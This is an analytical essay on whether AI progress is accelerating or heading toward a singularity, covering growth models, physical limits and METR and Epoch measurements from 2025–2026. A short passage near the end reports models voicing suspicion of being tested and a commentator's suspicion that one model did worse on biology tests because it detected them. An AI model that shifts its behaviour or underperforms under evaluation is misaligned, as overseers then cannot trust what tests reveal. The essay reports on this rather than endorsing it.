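Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without an asymptote is the normal case for a feedback loop. The mathematics is sound, but few people expected growth to become infinite anyway. His result is probably more useful as a warning that continuous models become unreliable once they predict doublings much shorter than a round of the feedback loop. In Forethought's simulation, for example, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days at the median speed-up. If the gains depended on three-month training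 runs, about eight doublings would have to happen at once, and none could help produce the others. Faster methods, such as fine-tuning an existing model, would reduce this problem only if they could supply most of the improvement.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks, may take seconds, but an AI system that redesigns only its scaffold, not the underlying model, will probably soon run out of useful changes. The fastest kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

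A minimum generation time changes the shape of growth. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter. If each round multiplies ability by a fixed factor, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds the second case quite plausible and expects four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth accelerates. Near the end of this phase, the growth rate rises more slowly.
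3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off.

Suppose that the first round of the second phase takes six months, each later round is 10% shorter, and every round doubles ability. With no minimum round length, growth would reach a vertical asymptote after five years. If no round can take less than a week, the rounds stop getting shorter after about four years and ten months, when ability has doubled 31 times and is about two billion times its original level. From then on, ability doubles every week, which is exponential growth with no asymptote.

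So a minimum generation time may matter very little to people living through such a change. Ord makes a similar point about a tenfold speed-up, which fits ten years of progress into every year without changing the shape of the curve. He thinks even that could be dangerously fast.

The ceiling on an intelligence explosion could be anywhere from just above the starting point to the limits of physics. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and some chaotic systems may be impossible to predict. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network far worse than the best algorithm. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. Ord adds that an explosion might stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that starts it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and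 neither might produce the perfect reasoner that some arguments assume.

### What physics allows

The speed of light limits any growth that needs more space. Sandberg points out that the volume within reach after time t is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. Because this maximum volume grows with the cube of time, its growth rate is 3/t, which is 2% a year after 150 years and 0.1% after 3,000 years. If each cubic metre can support only a limited amount of activity, even steady exponential growth must eventually end.

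Knowledge doesn't need more space as directly, because people can store information more densely, but the Bekenstein bound sets a limit here too. Sandberg puts it at around 10^43 bits for a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre. A one-terabyte disk holds about 10^13 bits, so a disk of that mass would have room for roughly 100 more doublings. At two years each, they would take about two centuries, but in Yudkowsky's halving series they would use up all that room in less than four years.

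Energy limits the speed of computing. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and it depends on the temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. Anbar Jafari and colleagues combine this with limits on memory and communication to derive conditions under which runaway growth is impossible. The step from computing to capability is weaker, because better algorithms can get more out of each operation. A power limit rules out an asymptote only if there is also a limit on how much capability a given amount of computing can add.

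Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he considers a planet converted into the best possible computers a reasonable approximation to one, because today's computers are so far from the physical limits. Those limits are therefore a weak argument against a very large change.

### Faster minds and cleverer minds

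Intelligence might not approach a vertical asymptote even if computing power did. Like Chalmers, Hutter separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, but he also asks who would notice either. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world.

If the extra computing power speeds up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. In principle, they could live through an infinite future before a finite date. Suppose their world starts at normal speed, and its speed follows a hyperbola with an asymptote one year away. One second before the asymptote, the inhabitants have experienced only about 17 years. The rest of their infinite future would have to fit into the last second, and the limits of physics would certainly stop the speedup during that second.

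At first, people outside the simulated society could record events and play them back slowly. If the society ran a thousand times faster than theirs, a recording of one day would take them 2.7 years to watch at a comprehensible speed. They would fall further behind and eventually might observe only heat and apparent noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter doubts that they would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

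That seems too pessimistic about the early stages. People can check a proof or take a medicine without following the thinking that produced it, so they could recognise some results of greater intelligence. But Hutter is still right, more generally, that a mind that thinks a thousand times faster but reaches the same conclusions is not obviously more intelligent, and neither is a larger population of equally clever minds. He compares such a population to an ant colony, which seems more intelligent than a single ant, and notes that nobody knows whether this effect holds at every size.

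Outsiders' experience also depends on where the extra computing power comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter computes more and more efficiently until it can't be improved further. In an outward explosion, more and more matter is turned into computers. Outsiders could watch the first from a safe distance, but in the second they would compete with the machines for resources and probably lose.

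Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. Forethought, by contrast, considers such a software intelligence explosion slightly more likely than not. Hutter offered no calculation, and he was writing in 2012, before anyone had the data on algorithmic progress that Forethought uses. But Forethought's estimate is mainly about efficiency. Ord observes that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour, with ever more artificial researchers of a given quality, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

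### Asymptotes that depend on the measure

A change of scale can't remove an asymptote if both scales are unlimited. But many measures of ability have a maximum, and then the choice of measure can create or remove an asymptote.

Ord's example compares the percentage of tasks that a system gets right with the mean time between failures, which is how long it usually works before making a mistake. Suppose that a system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month:

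| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The middle column rises in a straight line. The last column is an exact hyperbola, 100/(10 − t), with an asymptote in month 10. Reaching it only requires the system to stop making mistakes on these tasks. Few systems achieve perfect reliability, but it isn't physically absurd.

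Physicists faced the same problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a mathematical singularity at the event horizon, and it took decades to establish that this was only a coordinate singularity, produced by the coordinates he used. The singularity at the centre remains when the coordinates change. Ord suggests applying the same test to AI. If an asymptote disappears under another reasonable measure, it was only a coordinate singularity.

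He warns that the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is similar in some respects. It could go to infinity for one kind of computer task while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. Reliability alone would not shorten the rounds of research either, because mean time between failures measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

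Hutter shows that growth in intelligence as a whole could reach a vertical asymptote. He and a colleague defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and scored it from 0 to 1. The most intelligent possible agent on this scale is called AIXI, although no computer can run it. If a machine's score I rises steadily towards 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity at a finite date.

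Hutter finds the original scale more natural, at least for a game such as chess, where a program that scores 0.501 is only slightly better than one that scores 0.5. But he also sees an argument for the other scale in a society of nearly perfect agents, where a tiny advantage might decide every contest, as fractions of a second do in sport, and the winner might take everything. Which scale matters depends on what the intelligence is for. He can't rule out that people are already close to the maximum, though he doubts it.

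### Models that predict infinity

The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen rejected growth models that produce impossible infinities. As Sandberg recounts, they required knowledge to be finite at every future date and above zero at every past date. For growth of the form dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge and g is a constant, only φ = 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both requirements. Knowledge becomes infinite at some future date if φ is above 1, and was zero at some past date if φ is below 1.

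Sandberg replies that a growth model, like a theory of gravity, can be useful without holding everywhere, and that people should judge it mainly by how well it fits past and present growth.

How good this defence is depends on how much room there is below the ceiling. Ord suggests representing a ceiling by a term that starts very small and eventually cancels growth. One example is

dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/K)

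where K is the ceiling and time is in years. Without the bracket, a curve that starts at A = 1 is a hyperbola with an asymptote after ten years. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the full equation reaches half of it only about an hour later than the hyperbola does. A forecaster who ignored the ceiling would have been almost exactly right for ten years. If the ceiling is only ten times the starting level, the full equation reaches half of it more than two years late, and the hyperbola was never a good guide.

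Anyone who relies on this defence therefore needs a reason to think the limits are far away. The limits on world population were close enough that its growth slowed long before von Foerster's date.

### What measurements can settle

Researchers might hope to detect an explosion by measuring how much technological progress speeds up further progress. The usual measure is an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. If the speed is A^p, where A is the level of technology, the elasticity is p, and any value above 1 implies a vertical asymptote. Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose tracking the elasticity in records of computing power, energy use and test scores, then using it to certify that growth is safe or warn that it isn't.

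Ord warns that such local measurements can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless researchers already know the form of f(A). The blow-up condition depends on every level up to infinity, and nobody can measure progress at levels that no machine has reached.

The elasticity of f(A) = A log A is 1 + 1/log A. When A is about 22,000, that is 1.1, the same as for f(A) = A^1.1, but only A^1.1 makes growth reach a vertical asymptote. To tell the two functions apart, researchers would have to see the elasticity fall. Under A log A, it falls from 1.1 to 1.05 only after A grows another 22,000-fold, and ordinary measurement error could easily hide that change.

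A low measured elasticity doesn't rule out an asymptote either. Suppose f(A) follows the square root of A until A reaches 1,000, and A² after that. Researchers would measure an elasticity of 0.5, well below the supposed threshold, throughout a thousandfold improvement, but the curve would still have an asymptote. Such a sharp change is artificial, but a new method or the automation of the last remaining task could have a similar effect.

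Unlike a measured elasticity alone, the physical limits that Anbar Jafari and colleagues describe can rule out an asymptote, because they apply at every level. The researchers therefore overstate what recent trends can show when they propose using them to certify safety.

Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also consider how the elasticity is changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Companies can measure these times fairly easily, and if the times stop falling, growth won't reach a vertical asymptote unless they start falling again.

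## What AI measurements of 2025 and 2026 say about the rate

Researchers can check whether AI is improving faster than it did a few years ago without knowing whether growth will ever reach an asymptote. A faster pace can mean several things. Suppose the best AI system can do tasks that take a person an hour, and this length has been doubling every six months. Then somebody invents a better method. The method might quadruple the length at once without changing the doubling time. It might permanently halve the doubling time. Or it might make the doublings come faster and faster, with one in the next six months, two in the six months after that, then three, then four.

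| Months after the invention | No change | Higher level | One-time step to faster growth | Growth rate that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 18 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| 24 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

After a year, a higher level and a step to faster growth both give 16 hours. After 18 months, the step to faster growth and the rising rate both give 64 hours. Telling the three patterns apart takes several measurements after the change. Only the last column could show super-exponential growth.

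### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. It isn't how long the AI itself works. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on each task in three test collections and times people on the same kinds of task. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

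chance of success = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β)

where h is the time a person needs, H is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon gets 80% of four-hour tasks right, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

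METR's tasks are also much tidier than most paid work. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when an algorithm scores it. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI agent can replace an employee for two days. This mainly affects estimates of how long the horizon is, and it affects the growth rate only if the gap in performance between tidy and messy work is widening or narrowing.

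In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026, METR (2026) calculated doubling times from different starting years:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |

A single increase in the growth rate at the start of 2024 would produce nearly the same doubling times as those in the first three rows, because the periods overlap. Suppose the horizon doubled every 378 days from 2019 through 2023 and every 89 days in 2024 and 2025. Dividing the days by the number of doublings gives an average doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 119 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. This calculation is only approximate, because METR fitted its trends to individual models. But the doubling times could fall this way even if growth didn't keep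 speeding up after 2024.

Part of the fall came from a change to the test. With METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set made the trend line steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

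The later readings don't show the doubling time shortening further. The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic put that of METR's trend at roughly four months. Both are longer than 89 days, but they come from different models and methods, so they aren't good evidence of a slowdown.

The series becomes unreliable in the range where a new acceleration would appear. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it evaluated in March 2026, a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warns that its current tasks can't support values above that. The suite has few tasks that long. With β at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on half of all 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon on two-thirds. On ten such tasks, the expected difference is fewer than two successes. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so a full doubling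 of the horizon, or about four months of progress at the recent pace, could go undetected.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them, so the index can keep rising after models score near the maximum on the easier tests.

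According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Other models improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI divided the data by date instead of by type of model, and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

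Epoch's two trend lines suggest that reasoning brought a jump in scores as well as faster growth. On 12 September 2024, the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6 and the line for reasoning models was at 137.3. The difference of almost 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Since then, growth has been fairly steady. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 14.9. The rates match this closely partly by luck. Dividing the period two months later, at GPT-5 Pro's record in October 2025, changes them to 12.8 and 18.2, because GPT-5 Pro was barely better than GPT-5. All 13 record-setting models are within about 2.2 points of Epoch's straight line, and they don't bend away from it in any consistent direction.

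In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. The score was nearly 2 points above the line, a small difference given that Epoch's 90% interval for a new record at that date ran from 162 to 171. For mid-November the line reached 168, with an interval from about 164 to 174. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Epoch found the two models nearly tied. He adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the index, so a faster trend in Anthropic's own scores may partly reflect its catching up.

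Some other series also sped up in 2024, by different amounts. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024, which is less than half the 90% it found in the ECI. It later repeated the test on four measures, and Tech Jacks Solutions, an IT firm, notes that one of them showed no acceleration.

The speed-up seems to depend heavily on written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Under this restriction, leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people roughly three minutes. The task length at which leading models reach 50% reliability, called their time horizon, has doubled about once a year since 2019.

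That slower trend is good evidence against the idea that everything about AI has begun to accelerate. It fits better with a one-time change, in which developers found a new method and then spent several years exploiting it. Some of the extra growth may be temporary, because companies were devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the training method behind the reasoning models, and that share cannot exceed 100%. But developers had little reason to improve what models can do without writing out their reasoning, so the slower trend may understate the progress that matters.

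### Points and doublings

A steady rise of 14 points a year on the ECI and a doubling of METR's horizons every four months could describe the same progress. When Epoch AI tested METR's horizons for acceleration, it took their logarithms first, which puts them on a roughly linear scale like the ECI's. If the horizon doubles three times a year while the ECI rises by 14 points, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. A model that scores 164 would then have eight times the horizon of one that scores 150, and one that scores 178 would have 64 times.

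The size of a point is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between models has meaning. When Epoch introduced the index, it used different units, in which the yearly gain was about 0.6. Epoch also refits the whole scale when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. Someone who believes that each point is worth more than the one before could read the same straight line as faster-than-exponential growth, and the index can't be used to test that belief.

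The change of pace in 2024 is harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale. GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model in the series, scored 137.6, and o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6. Around those scores, non-reasoning models were gaining 6 points a year and reasoning models 14. Stretching that part of the scale would increase both rates by the same proportion.

### Research inside the laboratories

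Reasoning models could have caused the acceleration of 2024 without an intelligence explosion, since people invented the method behind them. Evidence for a feedback loop has to come from the companies that use AI to develop AI, and most of it is self-reported.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reports that the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and notes that its own models made the ratings. The share can't go above 100%, so it can double only once more. It also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

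In an outside estimate from November 2026, METR put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report from Denar.mk, also gives a roughly twofold speed-up and says that many uncertainties remain. To make research 1.9 times as fast, AI has to cut the time research takes by about 47%, so it must also be helping a good deal with work that it doesn't lead.

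The 1.9-fold speed-up can also be compared with the effect of adding researchers. In the standard model of automated research, speed rises with the number of researchers to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, matching the speed-up would take nearly three times as many researchers. If λ is 0.3, the value Forethought uses when the number of computers is fixed, it would take more than eight times as many.

Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration and decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold in the company's safety policy. Mowshowitz objects strongly, and probably rightly, that the company can't be confident of this when METR's estimate is so close to 2 and its upper figure is well above 2. METR's estimate is for a newer internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. But whether the true figure is above or below 2 hardly matters for the rate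 claim. If the factor stays at 1.9, progress is still exponential, only faster. For the growth rate to keep rising, the factor would have to keep rising from one generation of models to the next, and a single estimate can't show that.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns what its models can do. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. In November OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model with "High" ability at AI self-improvement. Its tests included finding the cause of failed experiments, writing faster code for OpenAI's chips and reducing the time needed to train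 a small language model. Mowshowitz noticed a huge jump on the training test, but he didn't think the tests gave a full picture. The results show a higher level of ability, which could speed up later research, but something else could still limit how fast that research goes.

Companies also publish before-and-after comparisons. Mediasat reports that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast as an earlier research version of Claude, which needed 11 days. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, released about eleven weeks earlier, at less than a third of the cost. One pair of models on a benchmark that the seller chose to advertise is no basis for forecasting that costs will keep falling at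 that rate, which would mean a drop of about 200-fold in a year. The comparison does point to progress that an index of ability leaves out, because a cheaper model with the same score can run more experiments for the same money.

Release dates are a poor substitute for the generation times that Ord would have companies report. In Epoch's series, new records arrived every 65 days on average up to October 2025 and every 41 days after that, while the average gain fell slightly, from 2.3 points to 2. The shorter gaps could mean that generation times are falling, or that companies now release small upgrades they used to save for a larger one.

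### When a faster rate would become visible

If research at the leading companies has sped up, the published series may be too noisy to show it yet. If progress on the ECI had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year at the beginning of September 2026, the record would be less than 5 points above Epoch's old trend by the end of the year. The upper edge of the 90% interval is more than 6 points above that trend by then, so a doubled rate could look like ordinary variation until 2027. The steady line is evidence against a large acceleration during 2025 and early 2026, but it can't exclude one that began in the autumn.

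The tests may also become less reliable as the models improve. Denar.mk quotes Anthropic as saying that suspicions of being tested appear more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in that of its other recent models, which makes it harder to judge how these two would behave in ordinary use. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on some biology tests because it detected that they were tests. He has no proof, and there are more ordinary explanations for a low score. If he is right, benchmark results could level off while the models' ability keeps growing.

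Economic statistics respond more slowly still, and in early 2026 the economist Torsten Slok could find no sign of AI in them. Even a valuable technology can have a small effect on national growth. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for 5% of all work by 40%. This frees 2% of the workforce, so output can rise by about 2%. Spread over five years, that adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. Growth then returns to its old rate unless AI spreads to other tasks.

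Faster economic growth wouldn't establish that AI is improving faster. A company that starts using a two-year-old model raises its productivity without advancing AI. National productivity could therefore accelerate for a decade while AI improved at a constant rate.

### How strong the loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, sets out simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. Two of them introduced the paper in a post for METR (2026), which needs to know whether to expect an acceleration so that it can forecast how capable AI will become. They complained that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, which has caused a lot of confusion. Cunningham and his co-authors think the feedback loops are not currently strong enough for an explosion. This is compatible with METR's later estimate, because AI can make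 researchers almost twice as fast without each improvement leading to another of the same size.

The technologist Ramez Naam made a similar case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to one more on average (k = 1). Naam's estimate would roughly put k between 0.1 and 0.2, so each improvement people make would lead to a total of 1.1 to 1.25 improvements. The loop would add something useful to human research but come nowhere near replacing it.

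There are two good replies to Naam. First, he estimates the loop's strength in 2026, but nobody has measured how quickly that strength is changing. If it doubled every year, it would close a gap of 5 to 10 times in 2.3 to 3.3 years. Second, progress on research tasks may look flat until AI gains the last missing skill, since a system that can do nine-tenths of a project still can't finish it alone. These replies make the present gap a weak guide to the loop's strength at the end of the decade, but they don't show that the loop is about to become strong enough.

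In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a joint paper on the pace of AI development. It reports that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate research projects that take months by the middle of 2028. The recent trend is enough to produce this forecast, without any fall in the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, a doubling every four months gives about 1,700 hours by June 2028, which is roughly ten months of full-time work. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, so the date could well be later.

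## Whether either claim implies the other

Neither claim implies the other, and both can be true or both false. The forecast for mid-2028, for example, shows that an early date doesn't require ever-faster growth. In the scenarios below, progress "accelerates" only if its growth rate rises, so steady exponential growth, the weakest claim about the rate of progress, doesn't count.

| | Growth rate rises | Growth rate stays the same or falls |
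|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people before 2100 | AI takes over AI research in 2035, and each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last | Machines gain the same amount of ability every year and pass people in 2056 |
| Machines surpass people later or never | Technology follows a hyperbola with its asymptote in 2200 | Machines level off below human ability |

### Four possible futures

Suppose that AI systems take over AI research in 2035 and need another ten doublings of ability to surpass people at everything. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they surpass people after six and a half years, in 2041. Both claims are then true, but the acceleration brings the date forward by only about three and a half years. If every doubling took a full year, the AI systems would still surpass people in 2045.

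In the second future, Sandberg's linear takeover, human intelligence stays at X = 100 and machine intelligence is Y = 10 + 3t, where t is years after 2026. Machines pass people in 2056 and reach 232 in 2100. Their growth rate falls the whole time, from 30% a year at the start to 3% a year when they pass people.

People might not experience this as a slowdown, because in Sandberg's version the apparent intelligence of machines, and possibly their effect on the world, grows exponentially with their actual ability. If their usefulness doubles with every 6 points, a machine is 1/32 as useful as a person in 2046, equally useful in 2056 and 32 times as useful in 2066. Even on that scale, the growth rate never rises, because usefulness doubles every two years throughout.

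The weak point of the linear takeover is its assumption that X, the human score, stays constant. If better education or tools raised the human score by 1 point a year, the gap would close at 2 points a year and the crossing would move to 2071. If people gained 3 points a year, the machines would never catch up.

For the third future, suppose that the level of technology follows C/(2200 − t), which is the strongest form of the rate claim. Its growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until 2200, so it is about 0.6% a year in 2026, 1% in 2100 and 10% in 2190. Technology improves by only 74% between 2026 and 2100. The growth rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point in each decade of this century, so people would have trouble noticing the acceleration.

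The last future uses the logistic equation that Sandberg gives for a world with a finite number of useful facts to discover:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

Here X is knowledge, K is the most that anyone can know, and r sets the speed of growth. If machine ability follows the same equation, again starting at 10, with a ceiling of 80 and an initial growth rate of about 9% a year, it reaches 40 after 19 years and 79 after 63 years, but never reaches the human score of 100. The yearly gains get larger for the first 19 years, so a chart of the raw scores would look like acceleration even though the growth rate was falling from the start.

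If the ceiling is 120 and the initial growth rate is about the same, machines pass people after 40 years, even though the growth rate again falls throughout. So a forecaster who correctly predicts diminishing returns still has to consider where the ceiling is before ruling out a transformation this century.

The suddenness of a takeoff doesn't show which of these futures people are in. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, notes that a hard takeoff doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement does. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, because continuous growth can start slowly and become hyperbolic.

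In all four futures, the arrival of superior machines also counts as the transformation itself, which may be wrong. The economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion in July 2026 that little had changed since people "entered the intelligence explosion". He said most people used AI every day but still went to work and collected a paycheck, and employment had not suffered much. If he is right, predictions about when superior machines will arrive and when society will be transformed can come true decades apart.

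### Getting a date from a growth curve

Steady exponential growth implies a date only when combined with a threshold. If ability doubles every two years, each tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 6.6 years. Kurzweil's date of 2045 also depends on a threshold, although his growth curve is steeper.

Singular growth by definition reaches infinity at a finite date, and it crosses any high enough threshold close to that date. If growth is hyperbolic and the date is 100 years away, a tenfold gain takes 90 years, a hundredfold gain 99 years and a thousandfold gain 99.9 years. Von Foerster and colleagues could therefore name November 2026 without saying how large a population counted as too large.

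But the date is very sensitive to the exponent in the growth equation, as Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) with x = 1 at the start, which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n

The denominator reaches zero at t = n, so the asymptote is at n. The table also lists the times at which x reaches two ordinary thresholds.

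| Exponent | n | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 100 |
| 1 | Infinite | 6.9 | 13.8 | Never |

One unit of time is a year if x starts out growing at 100% a year. If it starts at 5% a year, one unit is 20 years, and the three asymptotes are 20, 200 and 2,000 years away.

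No measurement of technological progress is precise enough to determine whether or when the asymptote comes. If researchers estimated the exponent at 1.1, give or take 0.1, the asymptote could come after 5 units of time (at 1.2) or never (at 1.0).

The dates of the millionfold gain are much closer together, differing by only about 7% between exponents of 1.01 and 1, although only the first curve has an asymptote. At 1.01, x has grown a millionfold when the asymptote is still 87 units away. If the exponent is near 1, a forecaster would do better to pick a threshold, as with an exponential, and ignore the asymptote.

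Moravec also tried equations that use logarithms. The first one below is also Kurzweil's, and all three start with x = 1 and the same growth rate:

| dx/dt | Solution | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| x(1 + log x) | e^(e^t − 1) | None |
| x(1 + (log x)²) | e^(tan t) | 1.57 |
| x(1 + log x)² | e^(t/(1 − t)) | 1 |

The curve without an asymptote stays above the e^(tan t) curve until t is about 1.12, when both have grown roughly eightfold. Anyone comparing them before then would probably misjudge which one has the asymptote.

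A feedback loop gives only an interval, such as Chalmers's decades or Forethought's months, and no starting date.

People easily turn a rate into a date, as reactions to METR's estimate of a nearly twofold speed-up at Anthropic show. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away.

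The twofold speed-up alone can't establish that date. If full recursive self-improvement was two years away at the old pace, it is one year away at twice that pace, or eight to eighteen months across METR's range. If it was 20 years away, it is still ten years away. To estimate how far away it was at the old pace, a forecaster needs a scenario with its own assumptions, such as *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz calls METR's result several months ahead of that scenario, though he also calls the extrapolation naive and allows that bottlenecks may appear.

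### What would refute each claim

| Claim | What would count against it | What it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people by a given year | The year ends and they haven't | A falling growth rate, if progress still gets there in time |
| Progress is exponential | A growth rate that keeps falling for many years | A missed date |
| Progress is super-exponential | A growth rate that settles at a constant | A missed date |
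| Progress is singular | A limit on ability, or a minimum length for each round of research | A long stretch of slow growth |

The general claim is harder to test than a particular singular formula. The formula fails if its predicted date passes without a singularity, but someone can always fit a new curve with a later asymptote.

The same measurement can count against the rate claim and in favour of an early date. The nearly straight line on Epoch's index is evidence that the growth rate has not kept rising, if the index's scale is fair. But at that line's 14 points a year, a score 28 points above today's record is two years away, whereas at the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models it would be almost five. Citing the straight line to argue that superhuman AI is far off confuses the two claims.

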